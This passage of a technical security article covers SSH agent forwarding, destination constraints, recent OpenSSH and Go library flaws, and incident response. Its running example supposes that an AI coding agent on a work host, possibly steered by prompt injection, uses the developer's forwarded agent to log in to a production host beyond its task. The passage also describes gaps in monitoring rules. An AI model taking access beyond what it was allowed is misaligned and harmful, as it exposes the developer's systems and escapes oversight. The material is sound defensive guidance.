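In the example, the laptop, the SSH client on the work host and the SSH server on the Git server must also support the extensions, which in OpenSSH means version 8.9 or later. If the Git server doesn't support host-bound authentication, the SSH agent won't sign for it over a forwarded connection. Direct logins from the laptop don't need that support.

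GitHub probably lacks it, though the evidence is thin. In *Attempting to clone a github repository via SSH does not prompt 1p*, a post on 1Password's forum, a user's log shows a login to github.com. GitHub's server lists the signature algorithms it accepts, at the stage where a server would also announce host-bound authentication, but the log has no line for that. This is a single login, and GitHub may have changed since. There seems to be no public record either way for GitLab's hosted service or Bitbucket. Anyone can check a server with this command:

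```
ssh -v -T git@github.com 2>&1 | grep hostbound
```

No output means a constrained key won't work there through a forwarded SSH agent. The developer can still forward a separate SSH agent holding one key, or fetch and push from the laptop.

Constrained keys also can't sign Git commits, because the SSH agent must find a destination in the data it signs and a commit doesn't contain one. This protects the developer from forged signatures, but a developer who signs commits on the work host needs a separate key without constraints, which shouldn't give access to any server. Miller has raised the possibility of allowing a forwarded key to sign only Git data, but warned that security would then depend entirely on trusting the forwarding path.

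When the SSH agent refuses a request, it records the reason only in debugging logs, which are off by default. A developer whose fetch fails may never learn whether the cause was a missing host key or an old server, and may give up and load the key without constraints. Edge notes that after a refusal, a user may still be able to log in without the SSH agent by typing the key's passphrase. If `AddKeysToAgent` is on, the client may then undo the restriction by loading the key again without constraints, so turning that setting off is safer.

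### Restrictions that programs ignored

Miller designed constraints to fail safely. An SSH agent that doesn't understand a constraint should reject the key, and `ssh-add` then reports an error. In May 2026, the SSH library of Go, a programming language common in server tools, turned out to break this rule in two ways. The security company NCC Group found both flaws during work sponsored by Teleport.

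The first, CVE-2026-39832, affected destination constraints. When a program used the library to load a constrained key into an SSH agent, the library left the constraints out of the message, so the SSH agent accepted it as an ordinary key, according to OSV's *GO-2026-5006* (2026). The library's built-in SSH agent also ignored constraints it didn't support. OSV's *CVE-2026-39832* (2026) lists a severity of 9.1 out of 10. That seems high for a flaw that matters only to people who set constraints through a Go program, though they had no way of noticing it in normal use.

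The second, CVE-2026-39833, affected confirmation. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-39833* explains that the built-in SSH agent stored the instruction to ask before each use but never read it, so it signed every request without asking.

Both flaws affect all versions of the `golang.org/x/crypto` library before 0.52.0. The fixed version still can't display a prompt, so it refuses to load a key that requires confirmation, which may look like a new fault after an upgrade. Each program contains its own copy of the library, so its publisher has to rebuild the program with the fixed version. The command `go version -m /path/to/program` shows which version a program contains. SecureLayer7 recommends replacing any key that depended on confirmation in an affected program. OpenSSH's own `ssh-add` and `ssh-agent` don't use this library.

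Before version 9.6, OpenSSH applied constraints only to the first key if a hardware token held several, according to Intruder's *CVE-2023-51384*.

CVE-2026-73281, the locking bug that let remote clients load PKCS#11 libraries, also affected destination constraints. A user can lock the SSH agent with `ssh-add -x`, and it then refuses to sign until the user unlocks it. But the locked SSH agent also refused binding messages, and without a binding it treated a forwarded connection as local. Help Net Security's *Locking your ssh-agent exposed local-only keys until OpenSSH 10.5* (2026) remarks that locking therefore made the SSH agent more permissive.

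In the example, a hijacker on the work host could open a connection while the developer is at lunch, keep it open, and use it after the developer unlocks the SSH agent. The hijacker would then have the laptop's permissions and, with the production wildcard in place, could reach 12 production hosts that the constraints were supposed to make unreachable from the work host.

OpenSSH fixed the flaw in version 10.5, on 11 August 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-73281* traces the vulnerable code back to version 8.9 and gives the flaw a score of 3.5, which is low because an attack needs both a forwarded connection and a locked SSH agent. Until an update is available, Red Hat recommends not locking the SSH agent while forwarded sessions are active. The developer can lock it safely after closing those sessions, including shared connections in the background.

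The update has to reach the laptop. Its availability varies:

| System | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenSSH from the project itself | Fixed in 10.5 |
| Ubuntu | Fixed on 3 September 2026 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 | Fixed on 21 September 2026 |
| Debian 12 and 13 | Still vulnerable in November 2026 |

The Ubuntu date comes from OSV's *USN-8721-1* (2026) and the Red Hat date from Red Hat's *Bug 2514327 (CVE-2026-73281)* (2026). Debian's *CVE-2026-73281* classifies the flaw as minor and lists a fix only for future releases.

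### Testing that a restriction works

In several of these cases the key loaded without an error and the restriction simply had no effect, so a successful `ssh-add` command proves little. It is better to attempt something that the restriction should block:

| Restriction | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SSH agent | Run `ssh-add -l` on the work host | Only the Git key appears |
| Lifetime | Load the key with `-t 60`, wait two minutes, run `ssh-add -l` on the laptop | The key is gone |
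| Confirmation | Start a fetch on the work host and reject the prompt | The fetch fails |
| Touch | Start a fetch on the work host and don't touch the device | The fetch fails |
| Destination constraint | Log in from the work host to a production host, then fetch from the Git server | The login fails and the fetch works |

Before loading the key with constraints, the developer should stop the AI agent and try the production login from the work host with the unrestricted key. If that login fails, a later failure with the constrained key is not evidence that the constraint works. The fetch tests are valid only if Git has no other credentials to use on the work host.

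`ssh-add -T` can also check for constraints without involving another server. According to NetBSD's *ssh-add(1)*, it tests a key by making a signature and verifying it. The test data aren't a login request, so with a constrained key `ssh-add -T ~/.ssh/id_ed25519.pub` should fail on the laptop. If it succeeds, the SSH agent holds the key without its constraints. The developer should repeat the check after updating OpenSSH or switching to a password manager or another program that supplies its own SSH agent.

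## Detecting a hijack and recovering from it

When a hijacker logs in through a forwarded SSH agent, the destination records a valid login by the key's owner. Suppose the developer in the running example still forwards the unrestricted key, and the AI agent works under the developer's account. An administrator finds this line in the log of one production host:

```
Nov 10 14:02:11 prod07 sshd-session[20417]: Accepted publickey for dev from 10.0.5.20 port 51844 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:Qm3x...
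```

The fingerprint matches the developer's key, and the address belongs to the work host, which the developer uses every day. If the developer had typed `ssh prod07` there, the server would have logged the same line with a different time and port. The developer can tell that the login is wrong only by remembering not making it, and few people could be sure of that three weeks later.

### What each machine can show

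| Machine | Possible evidence | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Time, account, source address and port, key fingerprint | Who or what requested the signature |
| Work host | The process that connected to the forwarded socket, and its account | No record unless someone set up auditing beforehand |
| Laptop | When it was online, and possibly its signing requests | OpenSSH's SSH agent keeps no lasting record by default |

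OpenSSH servers have logged the fingerprint since version 6.3, released in 2013, according to *which ssh publickey was used to access an account* (2017). The log line doesn't name the key's owner, so the company needs its own register matching fingerprints to owners. At the more detailed VERBOSE log level, the server also records the file and line where it found the accepted key, as in a log Maupertuis posted in *Matching SSHD information in audit logs* (2019). VERBOSE is worth turning on because it makes a login through a key in an unusual file stand out.

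On the work host, Linux's audit system can record each connection to a socket. A rule that covers every `connect` call also records ordinary network connections, so a busy test suite adds many irrelevant records. An intruder with root can edit these records, and one with root on a destination can edit the logs there. The servers should therefore send a copy of each log line to another machine as they write it.

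The laptop's SSH agent can write debugging output if the developer starts it with `ssh-agent -d` and saves the result. The laptop's sleep and network records can help even without that output. If the laptop was asleep at 14:02, its SSH agent can't have signed the login, and the investigator should look for a copied key instead.

### Telling the AI agent from its user

If the developer and the AI agent share an account and a key, investigators can't tell from the destination's log which of them connected. The best remaining evidence is the AI agent's command record. An `ssh prod07` command in that record at 14:02 suggests that the AI agent connected, and the text it read just before may show whether someone injected the instruction. If the record has no such command, a compromised tool is more likely, although any process running under the account could also have edited the record.

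Separate keys make this much easier. These two lines show the developer connecting through the bastion with ProxyJump, and the AI agent using the certificate from the earlier log-reading task:

```
Accepted publickey for dev from 10.0.5.2 port 40112 ssh2: ED25519 SHA256:Qm3x...
Accepted publickey for logreader from 10.0.5.20 port 51902 ssh2: ED25519-CERT SHA256:Vt8k... ID work1-job4127 (serial 4127) CA ED25519 SHA256:h0Zp...
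```

The second line follows the format in *upstream* (djm, 2018), a change to OpenSSH's code that added the certificate's own fingerprint to the log. Earlier versions logged only the certificate's identifier, serial number and authority. According to *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), the authority's signature covers the whole certificate, so the AI agent can't change the identifier to another job's name. The serial number is zero unless the issuer sets one with `ssh-keygen -z`.

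ProxyJump also helps with attribution, because the developer's own logins then reach production from the bastion's address. A login from the work host with the developer's key is therefore suspicious in itself.

Even when the AI agent has its own key, investigators can use it only to trace a login to a credential, not to whoever used it. A malicious package running alongside the AI agent can log in with the AI agent's key, and an AI agent that can reach the developer's forwarded socket can still log in as the developer.

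Refused logins can also point to a stolen key. In *LogLevel INFO shows few details for Certificate invalid*, Lars posted a server's message about a valid certificate that arrived from a forbidden address. If the certificate is restricted to the work host's address, that message suggests someone has copied both the certificate and its private key. Other refusals in his log gave a reason but did not identify the account or certificate. OpenSSH 10.1 added enough detail to identify the refused certificate.

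### Where MITRE's signals fail

MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for SSH Session Hijacking* (2025) covers the technique numbered T1563.001. It recommends watching for unusual use of SSH agent sockets and for SSH activity without a new login. How well this works depends on the AI agent's account:

| Signal | AI agent has its own account and gets root | AI agent uses the developer's account |
|---|---|---|
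| One account uses another account's socket | Works, unless root first switches to the developer's account | Fails, because the account is the same |
| A process connects to an SSH agent socket | Works if the rule covers the right path | Also appears during ordinary fetches |
| SSH activity continues without a new login | Fails, because the hijack creates a new login | Fails for the same reason |

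The strategy's Linux rule names `/tmp/ssh-*` and SSH_AUTH_SOCK. On a work host with OpenSSH 10.1 or later, a rule that watches only `/tmp` misses every forwarded socket, so administrators should also watch `~/.ssh/agent`.

The missing-login signal fails because of how MITRE defines the technique. MITRE distinguishes hijacking an existing SSH session from creating a new one with a valid account, yet it counts access to the SSH agent's socket as a way to hijack. Someone who uses a forwarded SSH agent normally creates a new session, which the destination records. The signal does fit cases where an AI agent types into a tmux window in which the developer already has a production host open, because this requires no new login and therefore no signature from the SSH agent.

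Two related MITRE ATT&CK strategies are more useful here. *Detection of Remote Service Session Hijacking* suggests mapping the hosts each user normally accesses. In the example, the administrator could extend this to source addresses and raise an alert whenever someone uses the developer's key to log in to production from the work host. *Behavioral Detection of Remote SSH Logins Followed by Post-Login Execution* (2025) looks for suspicious programs or attempts to gain privileges soon after a login, for example within 60 seconds. It could catch a hijacker who tries to become root, but probably not an AI agent that only reads a log it shouldn't.

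When the AI agent shares the developer's account, the SSH client's parent processes are the best clue on the work host. They show whether the AI agent's program or the developer's login shell started the client. Checking them requires records of process launches, and it won't settle whether the developer asked for the command.

### The recovery sequence

The safest way for the investigator to log in to the work host is through a console, because logging in over SSH with forwarding on would give the hijacker access to another SSH agent. If SSH is the only way in, `ssh -a` turns forwarding off for that connection, and the login should use a temporary key that no other machine accepts.

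1. Close every forwarded connection. This comes first because it stops new signatures for everything on the work host at once, including malicious tools nobody has found yet. The developer should also close shared connections with `ssh -O exit`, or simply take the laptop off the network. If the hijacker may have had root, everyone else who forwards an SSH agent to that host has to disconnect too.

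2. Remove the keys from the SSH agent. After noting the output of `ssh-add -l`, which shows what was exposed, the developer runs `ssh-add -D`. If someone has overlooked a connection, the SSH agent behind it then has nothing to sign with. Since version 10.0, OpenSSH's SSH agent also deletes all its keys when it receives the signal SIGUSR1, so `pkill -USR1 ssh-agent` clears several SSH agents without their socket paths. Locking is a poorer choice, given the flaw that OpenSSH fixed in 10.5. The developer should quit any password manager that supplies its own SSH agent, and leave `AddKeysToAgent` off so that the client doesn't load the keys again.

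3. Isolate the work host and stop the AI agent. Sessions the hijacker has already opened don't need the laptop, so the administrator blocks the host's network traffic from outside it. On a virtual machine, a snapshot that includes memory preserves the running processes. Otherwise the administrator saves the process list and open connections before stopping the AI agent, then copies its command record, the tool output it received and the host's logs to another machine. Deleting the AI agent's workspace or restarting it first could destroy the only evidence of a prompt injection. The saved text may still contain the hostile instructions, so anyone who uses another AI agent to analyse it should give that one no credentials.

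4. Revoke the exposed keys and certificates. OpenSSH's `RevokedKeys` setting names a file of keys that the server refuses for every account, even if an old copy remains in somebody's `authorized_keys`. Red Hat's *Revoking an SSH CA Certificate* points out that OpenSSH doesn't distribute this file, so the company has to copy it to each server. It also warns that if the server can't read the file, it refuses public-key logins for all users. The administrator should therefore keep a session open during the change and test the list with `ssh-keygen -Qf`. Since version 10.3, OpenSSH servers accept several such files, so one can hold the keys from this incident.

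5. Search every reachable host for added keys. Until the search is finished, the production hosts should accept SSH only from one clean machine, because a hijacker who notices the revocation may return with a key they installed earlier. After removing unknown keys, the administrator ends all open sessions, since revocation affects only new logins.

6. Rebuild every host where the hijacker may have had root. Root can alter the SSH server, the logs and the tools used for the search, so a clean result from such a host proves little. The new system should come from a trusted image, with new passwords and keys for everything the old one stored. It also needs a new host key, because the intruder could have copied the old one and used it to impersonate the server. Clients can refuse the old host key through `RevokedHostKeys`.

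Replacing the developer's own key in step 4 is partly a precaution, because an ordinary hijack doesn't copy the key. But the hijacker may have reached the laptop, for example through Remote-SSH, and could have copied it from there. The developer should create the new key on a machine that was never connected to the work host, or on the laptop after rebuilding it. Once the old key is revoked, any later attempt to use it is a warning sign.

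A certificate that lasts only 15 minutes will probably expire before the revocation list reaches every server, so cancelling whatever lets the work host request new ones is more urgent than revoking the certificate. If the forwarded SSH agent held a certificate authority's key, the hijacker may have signed certificates that appear in no record, so revoking the known ones isn't enough. The company has to replace the authority and remove the old one from every server.

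### Finding keys in unexpected places

A search of `~/.ssh/authorized_keys` alone would have missed the key at Matrix.org, which was in root's `authorized_keys2`. This command lists the fingerprints in every file with a similar name, for comparison with the company's register:

```
find / -name 'authorized_keys*' -print -exec ssh-keygen -lf {} \;
```

However, the file can have any name if someone has changed the server's `AuthorizedKeysFile` setting, which also accepts wildcard patterns since OpenSSH 10.0. The administrator should print the configuration with `sshd -G` and check that setting first. They should also check `AuthorizedKeysCommand`, which gets keys from a program, and `TrustedUserCAKeys`. An intruder who adds their own certificate authority can log in without adding a key to any account.

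Automatic monitoring can have the same blind spot. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for SSH Key Injection in Authorized Keys* (2025) gives `/home/*/.ssh/authorized_keys` as the path to watch on Linux. That pattern misses root's home directory and `authorized_keys2`, though the strategy allows for other paths. The strategy also covers keys that attackers add through a cloud provider's management interface. A search of the server's files may miss these keys if it runs before they reach the server.

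### One visible login, 31 machines to check

In the example, the developer had forwarded the SSH agent to the work host from 13:45 to 14:30. The log of `prod07` shows one unexplained login during that time, and the administrator finds nothing odd in the others:

| Onward destination | Machines | What the log shows | What could still have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| `prod07` | 1 | One unexplained login | The hijacker installed a key or became root |
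| Other production hosts | 29 | No unexplained login | The hijacker deleted the entry, or arrived from `prod07` with another key |
| Git server | 1 | The AI agent's usual fetches | One of the "fetches" was the hijacker's |
| **Total** | **31** | | |

The forwarded SSH agent would have signed a login to any of these machines, and 45 minutes was more than enough time to log in to all 31. The one line the administrator found is no evidence that the hijacker stopped after one host.

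A search for the developer's fingerprint also finds only the first stage of the attack. From `prod07`, the hijacker could have used a newly installed key or a password stored there. The next server would then have logged a different source address and would not have logged the developer's fingerprint. The administrator therefore has to look for unknown keys and any unusual login from `prod07`, as well as repeats of the first line.

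Legitimate and hostile logins to the Git server both use the developer's key and come from the work host's address, so the administrator needs a different check there. If the Git service records repository names, the administrator can look for repositories outside the AI agent's task. The developer should review recent pushes, especially changes to build scripts, and replace any password that was ever in the code.

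The search also has to include the work host and the bastion, which accepts the same key. That makes 33 machines, plus the laptop if the developer used Remote-SSH. The search should go back to the first day the AI agent ran on the work host with forwarding on, because the hijack on 10 November may not have been the first. Ten forwarded logins a week for 12 weeks would have given the hijacker 120 opportunities.

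The administrator has to check all 31 destinations but doesn't necessarily have to rebuild them all. The intruder had a shell on `prod07`, so that host needs a rebuild if the developer's account can become root there. The other 29 can reasonably stay as they are if logs on a separate machine contain no unexplained login and the search finds no unknown key. Without those separate logs, the administrator can't rule out that an intruder with root erased the evidence, and would have to rebuild the most sensitive hosts on suspicion alone.
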